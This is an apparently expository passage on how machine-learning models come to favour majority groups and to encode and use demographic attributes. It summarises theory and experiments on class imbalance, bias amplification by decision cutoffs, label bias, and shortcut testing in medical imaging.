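A large group can dominate training even if the network never learns to recognise it. Suppose a formula has one weight, w, for a gap in a CV. The best value is −1 for men and 0 for women, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value. With 900 men and 100 women, the average loss is

0.9 × (w + 1)² + 0.1 × w²

The best compromise is w = −0.9, close to the ideal value for men. If w starts at 0, the ideal value for women, training steadily moves it away from there.

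A more flexible network could recognise women and learn a separate adjustment for their CV gaps. But only the women's examples change that adjustment, and training averages their effect over all 1,000 applicants. For errors of the same size, the adjustment grows a ninth as fast as one for men would. Until the network learns it, the network applies the men's rule to everyone. This mechanism differs from the one Pandey and colleagues describe.

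Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this problem for models with any number of weights. They split the total loss L into a majority part and a minority part:

L = L₁ + L₀

L₁ is the summed loss on the majority's examples and L₀ is the summed loss on the minority's, each divided by the number of examples in both groups combined. A "stereotypical" solution is a set of weights where the gradient of L₁ is zero, so training on the majority alone would stop there. A "representative" solution is one where the gradient of the full loss, L₁ + L₀, is zero.

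Under certain conditions, every stereotypical solution has exactly one representative partner, no further away than

4τ / δ

Here τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's loss near its flat points. The limit τ is small when the minority has few examples or its examples vary little. In the CV example with 990 men and 10 women, the best weight is −0.99, which is 0.01 from the men's value. The theorem guarantees a distance of at most about 0.06 if w stays between −1.5 and 0.5.

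Bachoc and colleagues also describe a "majority-training zone", the set of weights at which a small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. They prove that this zone includes all weights except those in small regions within 2τ/δ of the stereotypical solutions. A network with random starting weights is therefore very likely to begin by learning the majority's patterns. The minority may benefit too if it shares those patterns, but this is not guaranteed. Outside the zone, training never raises the minority's loss.

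The theorems require a smooth loss with definite curvature at every point where its gradient is zero, and a minority whose influence is small compared with that curvature. Even the example with 900 men and 100 women is not unbalanced enough to meet the second condition. Standard image networks contain functions with kinks, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them, and the curvature condition is hard to check for millions of weights.

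### How long the minority takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. They first trained it on the majority alone until it reached a stereotypical solution, then on all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. The new solution differed from the stereotypical one by only 0.6% of the length of the weight vector. Reaching it still took an average of 469 epochs over 30 runs, because the slopes between the two solutions were so small.

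The network in this experiment had to tell cars from trucks, and the researchers had removed most of the cars, so the minority was a class of object, not a social group. A network that has seen only trucks can do well by answering "truck" every time, which is a more extreme failure than applying to women the rules it learned from men.

The starting point was also deliberately unfavourable. In a related test, networks that started from the stereotypical solution took 600 epochs to classify 99% of the minority's training images correctly. Networks that started from random weights, which is more ordinary, took 140 epochs, about 40% more than the 100 they needed to reach 99% accuracy overall.

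In a larger set of experiments, the researchers used CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, and kept 50, 500 or 1,500 images of one class and 45,000 images of the other nine. The table shows how much extra training that class needed to reach 90% accuracy, as a percentage of the training needed to reach 90% overall. AdamW is a widely used alternative to SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

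| Network and training method | 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million weights), SGD | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 (11 million), SGD | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| ResNet-101 (42 million), SGD | 145% | 90% | 64% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 465% | 342% | 209% |
| ResNet-101, AdamW | 220% | 192% | 172% |

Larger networks had a shorter relative delay, but none avoided it. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in other networks, whose training accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% in the early epochs before recovering. The evidence that the delay grows with imbalance is experimental. Bachoc and colleagues prove a minimum time for moving from the stereotypical to the representative solution, but that minimum does not increase as the minority shrinks.

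They also studied census data, where the minority was high-income women, 3% of the training set. A neural network for tabular data needed about 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on these women than to reach it overall. But high incomes are uncommon in the data, which may partly explain the delay. Comparing these women with high-income men would help separate this cause from any effect of gender.

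Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, but another of their experiments gives reason for caution. They trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, on the same census data. As they added trees, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% in the training set, but on new data it rose only from 53% to 60% before levelling off. Most of the apparent gain was memorisation. Accuracy on everyone else in the new data fell slightly.

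*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) examines whether another training method would shorten the early phase in which only the majority is sure to benefit. It gives upper limits on the phase's length that depend on ψ, roughly the minority's share of the data multiplied by how sharply its losses curve. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ψ² for ordinary gradient descent and 1/ψ for idealised versions of AdamW and Muon, so halving ψ quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that AdamW or Muon always ends the phase sooner.

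The experiments support this. Lezane and colleagues trained networks to distinguish lodgepole pine forest from all other forest types. Aspen made up 1.6% of the data and was grouped with the other types, without its own label. Early in training, accuracy was 64% on aspen and 91% on the majority with AdamW, compared with 51% and 88% with SGD. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of words and word fragments rose throughout training with SGD, but with AdamW and Muon it rose briefly and then fell.

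AdamW looks less favourable in the table above because the table measures the minority's delay relative to the majority's progress. With AdamW, a model can learn the minority's patterns sooner while the relative delay stays the same. None of these experiments with AdamW or Muon involved social groups.

### One model or two

If the majority dominates a shared model, an employer might consider training a separate model for each group. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues compare the two approaches in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024). They take the difference in test error between the groups under one pooled model and divide it by the difference under separate models. A ratio above 1 means that pooling widens the gap. They call this bias amplification too, but their measure compares test errors rather than selection rates.

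Training one model on pooled data can widen the gap in error between groups even when they are the same size. Suppose groups A and B need different weights on a measurement whose variance is 2 in A and 1 in B. A's examples have twice the influence on the shared weight, so it ends up twice as close to A's ideal value as to B's. If the ideal values are 1 apart, the mean squared error from using the wrong weight is 0.22 for A and 0.44 for B. With enough data, separate models would reduce both errors to zero.

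Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the more realistic case of limited data and noisy labels. When a model has more parameters than training examples, pooling generally widens the gap, especially if the number of input features is close to the number of examples. Longer training makes this worse. When a model has fewer parameters than examples, pooling tends to narrow the gap, and longer training helps. Hall and colleagues found that amplification mostly declined during training, but this doesn't conflict with those results because they compared predictions with labels. Together, the findings mean that no single rule for when to stop training will suit both measures.

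Pooling is most useful when the groups follow the same rule but one has less reliable labels. Subramonian and colleagues gave wrong labels to 5% of a set of red handwritten digits and 25% of a set of green ones, then trained an image network on them. When each colour had its own model, the error rates differed widely because the green model had learned from poorer labels. A single model trained on both colours had a much smaller gap, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones. An employer with unreliable records for women might also do better with a shared model, if the same qualities predict success for both sexes and the errors in the women's records are random.

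The formulas assume normally distributed features and a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its input. Such a network cannot learn to detect an applicant's sex and then change how it interprets a CV gap, so the formulas may not hold for networks that can. To apply them, a developer would also need good estimates of each group's feature variances and label noise, which are hard to get for a small group. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, argues that developers still cannot predict from a dataset how biased the resulting model will be, so they have to use trial and error.

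## How a learned group feature changes decisions

A network's last layer typically turns a weighted total of its features into a probability. Suppose one feature is +1 for men and −1 for women, and its weight is 0.405. If the other terms add up to zero, a man gets a probability of 60% and a woman gets 40%. If the weight is 0, the network still encodes sex, but this feature doesn't change anyone's probability. An employer using the network also needs a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, and that rule can affect the decisions more than the size of the weight does.

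### Records that favour men

Suppose that all the applicants for a job are equally qualified and that 80% of them are men. Past employers hired 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so the difference in the records comes entirely from the employers. A model that cannot tell men from women predicts the overall hiring rate for everyone:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A model that recognises sex predicts 60% for men and 40% for women. The employer selects everyone whose prediction is at least 50%.

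| | Model that ignores sex | Model that uses sex |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a man | 56% | 60% |
| Prediction for a woman | 56% | 40% |
| Men selected | all | all |
| Women selected | all | none |
| Decisions matching the records, men | 60% | 60% |
| Decisions matching the records, women | 40% | 60% |
| Decisions matching the records, everyone | 56% | 60% |

When the model uses sex, its decisions match only four percentage points more of the records, and its average logarithmic loss falls only from 0.686 to 0.673. Training that minimizes average error still favors using sex, because it favors any reduction in error. The gap between men and women grows from 20 percentage points in the records to 100 in the decisions, a bias amplification of 40 points on Hall and colleagues' measure.

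### Lower scores and more errors

A model can harm women by giving them lower scores than equally qualified men, or by making more mistakes about them. In the table, the model that uses sex gives women lower scores, but its predictions differ from the records for 40% of each sex, so an auditor who compared only error rates would find no problem. The model that ignores sex treats men and women alike, but its predictions differ from the records for 60% of women and 40% of men, so the same auditor would conclude that it works worse for women.

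Those disagreements come from unfair records, but either harm can also occur without the other when the records are accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified. A model selects 45 qualified men and 15 unqualified men, which makes 20 mistakes. If it selects 35 qualified women and 5 unqualified women, it also makes 20 mistakes about women, but it selects 70% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men. If it instead selects 45 qualified women and 25 unqualified women, it makes 30 mistakes about women, but it selects qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, and the 10 extra mistakes favour women.

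### What a cutoff does

The 20-point difference in predictions becomes a 100-point difference in selection rates because the cutoff lies between the 40% predicted for women and the 60% predicted for men. The employer would select everyone at a cutoff of 35% and nobody at a cutoff of 65%. If the predictions were 51% for men and 49% for women, the employer would still select every man and no women at a cutoff of 50%.

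Leino and colleagues proved that choosing the most likely answer for each person can over-represent the most common answer. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* that this over-representation is closely tied to uncertainty and disappears if the model can identify everyone's true answer. They studied a commercial file of US voters in which software had predicted each person's race. In North Carolina, the software labelled 28.2% fewer people as African American than described themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9.

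A model can also draw each answer at random according to its probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of photographs of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A model that chooses the most likely label labels all of them nurses, while one that draws labels at random labels two-thirds of them nurses. The difference grows if a model's outputs become training data. An employer who selected no women this year and trained next year's model on those decisions would get even lower predictions for women.

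Some networks act more as if they drew labels at random in the proportions found in the training data, even though nobody designed them to. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to tell animals from objects after changing the labels of 30% of the cats to "object". They trained it until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and it then called roughly 30% of new cats objects. Other animals were largely unaffected. A network that always chose the most likely label would have called every cat an animal, because 70% of the training cats still had that label. If a network learned the hiring records in the same way as Nakkiran and Bansal's network, it would select about 60% of men and 40% of women, reproducing the employers' bias without amplifying it.

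Differences between applicants within each group also reduce the effect of a cutoff. Suppose men and women have the same range of qualifications, which spreads the men's predictions evenly between 30% and 90% and the women's between 10% and 70%. The averages are still 60% and 40%, but a cutoff of 50% now selects 67% of men and 33% of women.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found much smaller effects. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older language model, score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100, with names assigned at random to indicate sex and race. Black men scored 0.3 points lower on average than otherwise similar white men. If every candidate who scored at least 80 were hired, about 35% of the total, Black men's chance of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's. White women's chance would be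 1.4 points higher than white men's, and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

### When places are limited

An employer with a fixed number of places takes the applicants with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. Suppose 1,000 people from the original example apply for 100 places. The model that ignores sex gives them all the same score, and if the employer breaks the tie at random, about 80 men and 20 women get places. The model that uses sex ranks all 800 men above all 200 women, so every place goes to a man. This would happen even if the model predicted 90% for men and 89% for women.

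Even when qualifications vary and the scores spread out, all 100 places still go to men, because about 267 men and no women have predictions above 70%.

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) describe a similar problem on a website that ranks job seekers for employers. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would consider the applicant relevant. Employers pay less attention to people further down the list. Under a standard formula for this decline, the men get an average of 71% of the attention that the top position receives, and the women get 39%. (Singh and Joachims describe the women as getting 30% less exposure, but 39% is 45% less than 71%.) The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher, and Singh and Joachims note that this difference could come from 3%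 of employers being biased against women.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) objects to giving all the places to the highest scorers. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's argument that if people with equal claims deserve equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. The paper proposes a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. If the employer used the model's predictions as the odds, women would get about 14 of the 100 places instead of none. They would get 20 without the biased predictions, but a lottery doesn't correct the scores it uses. The lottery would help more if many employers used the same model, because the same women would no longer be rejected every time.

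### Wrong labels in one group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker tested how wrong labels affect networks that read medical images. In each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they relabelled a random 25% of the patients with disease in one group as healthy, as if doctors had missed the disease. They trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them against the original labels.

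The table orders the combinations by subgroup separability, measured as before by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The last column is calculated from how common disease is in each group.

| Dataset and image type | Group with wrong labels | AUC | Share of the group's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, retina | Women | 0.642 | 5% |
| HAM10000, skin | Women | 0.723 | 3% |
| HAM10000, skin | Aged 60 or over | 0.803 | 7% |
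| PAPILA, retina | Aged 60 or over | 0.812 | 8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin | Darker skin types | 0.891 | 3% |
| CheXpert, chest X-ray | Aged 60 or over | 0.920 | 24% |
| MIMIC, chest X-ray | Aged 60 or over | 0.930 | 19% |
| CheXpert, chest X-ray | Non-white | 0.936 | 23% |
| MIMIC, chest X-ray | Non-white | 0.951 | 16% |
| CheXpert, chest X-ray | Women | 0.980 | 23% |
| MIMIC, chest X-ray | Women | 0.986 | 17% |

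The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. As separability rose, the group with wrong labels lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC, where men also did significantly worse. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network had learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer examples for learning the men's rule.

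Suppose a network trained on correct labels would give a patient a 60% chance of disease. If the network can recognise the patient's group, and a quarter of the patients with disease in that group are wrongly labelled healthy, it learns to predict 45% instead. With a cutoff of 50%, the patient is no longer diagnosed. A patient with a 90% chance drops to 67.5% and is still diagnosed, so the harm falls on uncertain cases. If the network cannot recognise the group, and the group makes up 40% of patients with disease, the wrong labels lower everyone's prediction by a tenth. The first patient's prediction then falls from 60% to 54%, which is still above the cutoff.

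The last column of the table shows a weakness in the comparison. Disease was much more common in the chest X-ray datasets, so relabelling 25% of positive cases changed 16% to 24% of the group's labels, compared with 3% to 8% in the other datasets. The chest X-ray groups would probably have lost more accuracy even if separability made no difference. The chest X-ray datasets were also far larger, and larger test sets make small losses easier to detect.

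Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoid much of this problem by using a single dataset and task. They trained networks to tell whether breast tissue in a mammogram was dense. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they divided the images into three random groups, which no classifier could tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled the tissue of 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense.

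The researchers used a separate validation set to choose the cutoff at which the network would wrongly classify 10% of non-dense images as dense. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with the same kind of wrong labels as in training. The table shows the share of truly dense images in the affected group that the network classified as dense.

| Group with wrong labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on wrong labels, cutoff from correct labels | Trained on wrong labels, cutoff from wrong labels |
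|---|---|---|---|
| One random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE (8.3%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic (89%) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Wrong labels on Fujifilm or GE images harmed the network's performance almost only on images from the same manufacturer. When the Fujifilm labels were wrong, for instance, the network still identified at least 90% of dense images from the other two manufacturers. This is good evidence that separability can confine the damage to one group, although the images were grouped by scanner manufacturer, not by sex or race.

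The Hologic results show how strongly the cutoff affects the network's decisions. With correct validation labels, the network's scores for dense images fell, but the cutoff could fall with them. When the validation labels were wrong, many dense images counted as false alarms, which pushed the cutoff up. The network then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. It also identified only 82.8% of the dense GE images and 84.4% of the dense Fujifilm images, even though their labels were correct.

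### Damage that fairness measures miss

In Stanley and colleagues' random-groups experiment, with the cutoff set from wrong labels, the network identified 82.6%, 82.8% and 82.6% of dense images in the three groups. These rates differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the network very nearly satisfies equal opportunity. But it misses about nine more of every 100 dense images than a network trained on correct labels.

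Jones and colleagues therefore warn that measures of the gap between groups may fail to detect this kind of bias when separability is low. To find it, a hospital has to check the network's overall performance against reliable labels. High separability creates a gap that makes the damage easier to notice, but it also concentrates the damage on the people whose cases doctors had already missed more often.

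### People who are unlike their group

Using group information moves the prediction for a person towards their group's average, so it harms people most when they are much better than that average. In the earlier test-score example, the best prediction is halfway between an applicant's score and their group's average (0 for A and 1 for B). An A applicant whose true quality is 0 gets a prediction of 0 on average, which is correct. An A applicant whose true quality is 2 gets a prediction of 1 on average, while an equally good B applicant gets 1.5. If the employer ignored the group, both would get 1.33 on average.

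*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes such differences between equally able applicants as a general result of Aigner and Cain's model. Weak applicants from group A benefit because the prediction moves them up towards the average, but they gain little if their scores are still too low for a place.

A similar problem occurs in image recognition. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise whether celebrities in the CelebA photographs had blond or dark hair. Blond hair was much more common among the women, and blond men were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and hair colour. The network was 94.8% accurate on new photographs overall, but only 41.1% accurate on the group where it did worst.

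On the training photographs, accuracy was at least 99.9% for every combination, so the network had learned the right answers for the unusual people it had seen but not how to recognise new ones. Another training method, which minimised the highest loss among the combinations and stopped early, raised the lowest accuracy on new photographs to 88.3%, so the photographs contained enough information to classify most of these people correctly. A developer who checked only average accuracy could easily miss the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, and may include too few unusual cases to choose a better model reliably.

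De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, found the same pattern in a task closer to recruitment. They collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text, after removing the sentence that stated the occupation. The simplest classifier, whose only input was which words appeared, recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of those surgeons, but they would have been only 11.6% of the surgeons a recruiter found using this classifier.

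The classifiers also identified men's occupations less reliably when men were the minority in them. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and women's advantage in having it correctly identified was 0.85 for the simplest classifier and 0.82 for a neural network. To test whether the classifiers used gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and changed nothing else. This changed the predicted occupation in 5.5% of biographies for the simplest classifier and 4.6% for the neural network. The simplest classifier had labelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but it labelled them as surgeons when their biographies used male words.

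Using gender did not always produce a gap. The neural network gave some weight to the word "women" even in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. It may have used gender to separate similar occupations, such as physician and surgeon, though these weights are only a rough guide to what affects a prediction.

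## Whether networks use the group information they encode: tests on medical images

De-Arteaga and colleagues could swap words such as "he" and "she" in a biography to test whether a classifier used gender. Nobody can do the same for race in an X-ray, because we don't know which details of the image reveal it. Researchers in medical imaging therefore use less direct tests, and the results depend on the disease, the attribute, and how strongly the two are correlated in the data.

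### What medical images reveal

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally think impossible. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on three collections of chest X-rays, and stayed above 0.91 when they tested a network on collections not used in its training. Networks could also recognise race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

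Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks predicted race. They could barely predict it from body-mass index alone (AUC 0.55) or from recorded diagnoses (0.61 at most). Combining age, sex, disease and body build raised the AUC only to about 0.65. A network given one ninth of an X-ray did almost as well as one given the whole image. Networks also predicted race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers never identified a feature that explained the result.

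Tissue samples also contain information about the patient's group. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1.3 million microscope slides from 257,322 patients in a New York health system. Networks trained to predict these traits from the slides had an average AUC, across the organs tested, of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The results varied widely. The AUC was 0.97 for sex in stomach tissue but 0.53 for race in the pancreas, which is barely better than guessing. Groups differ in which diseases they have, so a network might recognise the group from the disease. But when Chen and colleagues trained networks on sets of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUC was still 0.87 for sex in stomach tissue and 0.73 for race in skin.

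A network can predict an attribute with a high AUC without having found a physical sign of it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to other hospitals. The researchers concluded that the networks predicted race indirectly, by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

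All these results concern the first link in the explanation, that the input reveals the group. Gichoya and colleagues combined their finding that networks can recognise race with earlier studies, in which networks trained to detect disease wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. They wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes" for different racial groups, but acknowledged that their work had not established any new disparities. A network that can recognise race may perform worse for Black patients for reasons unrelated to that ability. In pathology, Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer diagnosis that found significant gaps between groups in 29.3% of tasks, but they warn that such a gap doesn't show that a network used group information.

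### Why a successful probe does not show use

Gichoya and colleagues also found that a probe could predict race from the representation of a network trained to detect disease. In an earlier version of their study, they concluded that such networks are "likely to learn unintended cues related to race" and to use them in their decisions, even when race is poorly correlated with the disease.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected that this doesn't follow. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers:

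| Patient | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The network's last layer detects the disease by adding the two numbers, and the sum is the same for both groups. A probe that subtracts them identifies the group perfectly. But the probe has learned its own weights, so its success does not show that the last layer's weights respond to the group. If a probe fails, the network is probably not using group information.

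Glocker and colleagues then compared probes on four networks. One was trained to detect disease on X-rays from all patients in CheXpert, a large public collection, and another on X-rays from only the white patients. The third was trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs from ImageNet, without any medical images. The fourth was untrained, with random weights. The table shows the AUC for recognising each race.

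| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday objects | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first network's representation revealed race no better than that of a network trained on everyday objects. It should have revealed race better if training had made the network learn race because race helped to predict disease. Much of the information about race seems to survive almost any processing of the image, which is a reason to doubt that a successful probe supports even the third link.

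The disease network also encoded race much less strongly than it could have. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's. This network was no better at detecting disease, which suggests that information about race helped little in detecting the conditions they studied.

### Other explanations for a gap

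Glocker and colleagues also examined the performance gaps that had prompted the concern. They studied the outputs "no finding", meaning the X-ray looks healthy, and "pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the lungs. For each output, they set one cutoff for all patients so that 20% of those without the label would wrongly receive it. The rate of false "no finding" results was about 3 percentage points higher for Black patients in CheXpert and 5 points higher in MIMIC-CXR.

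Black patients in both collections were younger than white patients, and the groups had different rates of disease. The researchers therefore resampled the test images to equalise the groups' sizes, ages and disease rates. The gaps in false "no finding" results nearly disappeared, though the networks had not changed. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other showed much the same gaps as before, which suggests the gaps came from the mix of patients in the test data.

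Resampling helps to explain a gap between groups but does not remove it for the hospital's patients. If a network uses signs of youth as evidence of health, and Black patients are younger, it will miss more disease among Black patients even if it does not use race. Matching the groups by age hides that effect.

After resampling, networks still detected pleural effusion less often in Black patients, and in CheXpert they also ranked Black patients less accurately. To see whether race might be responsible, Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a representation varies most. The main direction separated patients by disease. Younger patients tended to lie towards the healthy end, but the researchers saw no comparable pattern for sex or race. Statistical tests did find a small shift in the network's effusion scores for Black patients. The researchers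 concluded that there was no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak connections.

### How shortcut testing works

A more direct test is to change how strongly a network encodes the attribute and check whether its decisions become more or less fair. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this mainly for age. Age is a hard case because a network may be right to use it for some diseases, such as Alzheimer's. They count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition is broader than the usual one because it can include effects based on a real and lasting relation between age and disease.

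Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, then use a probe to predict the patient's age from its last representation. A smaller average error in years means stronger encoding.
2. Measure how much the network's error rates change with age, separately for patients with and without the disease. A score of zero for unfairness means that neither rate rises or falls with age.
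3. Add a second output, or head, that predicts age from the same representation. At each training step, the layers that both heads share now follow a combined gradient:

   disease gradient + λ × age gradient

A positive λ makes the shared layers learn to encode age more strongly, while a negative λ reverses the age gradient and makes them learn to encode it less. Researchers train many networks with different values of λ and measure encoding and unfairness in each. Brown and colleagues used 25 values and five random starts for each, which gave 125 networks. Researchers then leave out networks that detect the disease poorly and calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness among the rest.

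If the network's unfairness depends on how much it encodes about age, unfairness should increase or decrease with that encoding. If the network encodes age without using it, changing the encoding should have no consistent effect on unfairness.

The researchers applied the test to a public set of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ordinary networks trained to detect effusion encoded age weakly. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age.

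In this dataset, patients with effusion were on average about three years older than those without. Brown and colleagues also left out some of the images to make a biased version, in which the gap was 11 years, and a balanced version, in which the ages roughly matched. They then tested networks on two other tasks, detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in CheXpert and recognising acne in photographs of skin. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair.

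| Diagnosis and attribute | Relation between them | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | Found: 3 years older with effusion | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | Built in: 11 years older with effusion | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | Removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly and race | Left as found | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
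| Acne and age | Found: 19 years younger with acne | 0.18 | 0.075 |

Reversing a gradient changes the whole representation, so it could affect fairness for reasons unrelated to age. Pandey and colleagues' layer has the same problem. The balanced data provide a control, since age no longer predicted effusion in them, and there reversing the gradient had no consistent effect on fairness.

### The same encoding, different unfairness

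Some networks trained on the balanced data encoded age about as strongly as some trained on the biased data. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose probes predicted age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The disparity averaged 1.6% per decade of age in the 24 networks trained on balanced data and 47% in the 43 trained on biased data. A hospital could not have determined which kind of network it had from how well a probe predicted age.

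These percentages are changes in odds, not percentage points. If a network detected half of the effusions in 40-year-olds and its odds of detecting one rose by 47% with each decade of a patient's age, it would detect 76% of them in 70-year-olds. If the odds rose by 1.6% per decade, it would detect 51%.

The biased data also provide some of the best evidence for the third link, because the researchers changed how well age predicted the label and could see whether the encoding changed. For networks without a second head, the probe's average error in predicting age fell from 11.8 years with the original training data to 9.2 with the biased data. Part of this improvement may have come through effusion itself, which predicted age better in the biased data. The AUC for detecting effusion also rose, from 0.882 to 0.901, as we would expect if using age lowered the average error in detecting it. When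 Brown and colleagues reduced the encoding, the unfairness fell by about half and performance dropped only slightly. All four links seem to hold here, but the data had been altered to strengthen the relation between age and disease.

In the original data, networks that encoded age less were only slightly fairer, and they detected effusion less well, so some of the age information was useful for detecting effusion.

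The dependence on race in detecting cardiomegaly is more striking because nobody had built it into the data. The usual explanation also fits it less well, because some networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer and had just as high an AUC, so using race had brought no visible gain in accuracy. Race may have been an easy feature that the network learned early and could have replaced with others. Or using it may have lowered the training loss too little to affect the AUC. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that networks used race to detect effusion in the same collection, so whether networks use race can differ between diseases even when the patients come from the same hospital.

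### Unfairness without a shortcut

Varying the network's encoding of age did not significantly change how unfair it was in recognising acne, although an age shortcut had seemed likely. Patients with acne were much younger than other patients, and the network encoded age strongly. It was also considerably worse at recognising acne in older patients, with a disparity as large as 53% per decade.

Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Acne may look different in older people, and the network may have seen too few examples to learn those differences. The labels or images may also be worse for some ages. Jones and colleagues' mislabelling experiment showed that wrong labels alone can harm one group. Removing age information would not solve any of these problems.

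The acne result does not clearly rule out a shortcut, though. Its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that Brown and colleagues treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Only the effusion result has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but p-values depend partly on how many networks the researchers chose to train. Brown and colleagues say their method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size.

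The test also needs reliable measurements of fairness and an intervention that changes the encoding over a wide range. If a group has few patients, random variation in its error rates could hide a real dependence of fairness on the encoding or create a false one.

### Removing information from a finished representation

Shortcut testing requires training a family of networks. Another approach removes the attribute from a network's representation without changing the network. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to foundation models, which are networks trained on large image collections for reuse in many tasks. The study used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and did not change how disease and patient characteristics were related in the data.

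For each characteristic, the researchers used a linear formula to predict every number in the representation from that characteristic, then subtracted the predictions. They trained a new linear classifier to detect disease from what remained. If its AUC was lower than the original classifier's, the original had benefited from the removed information.

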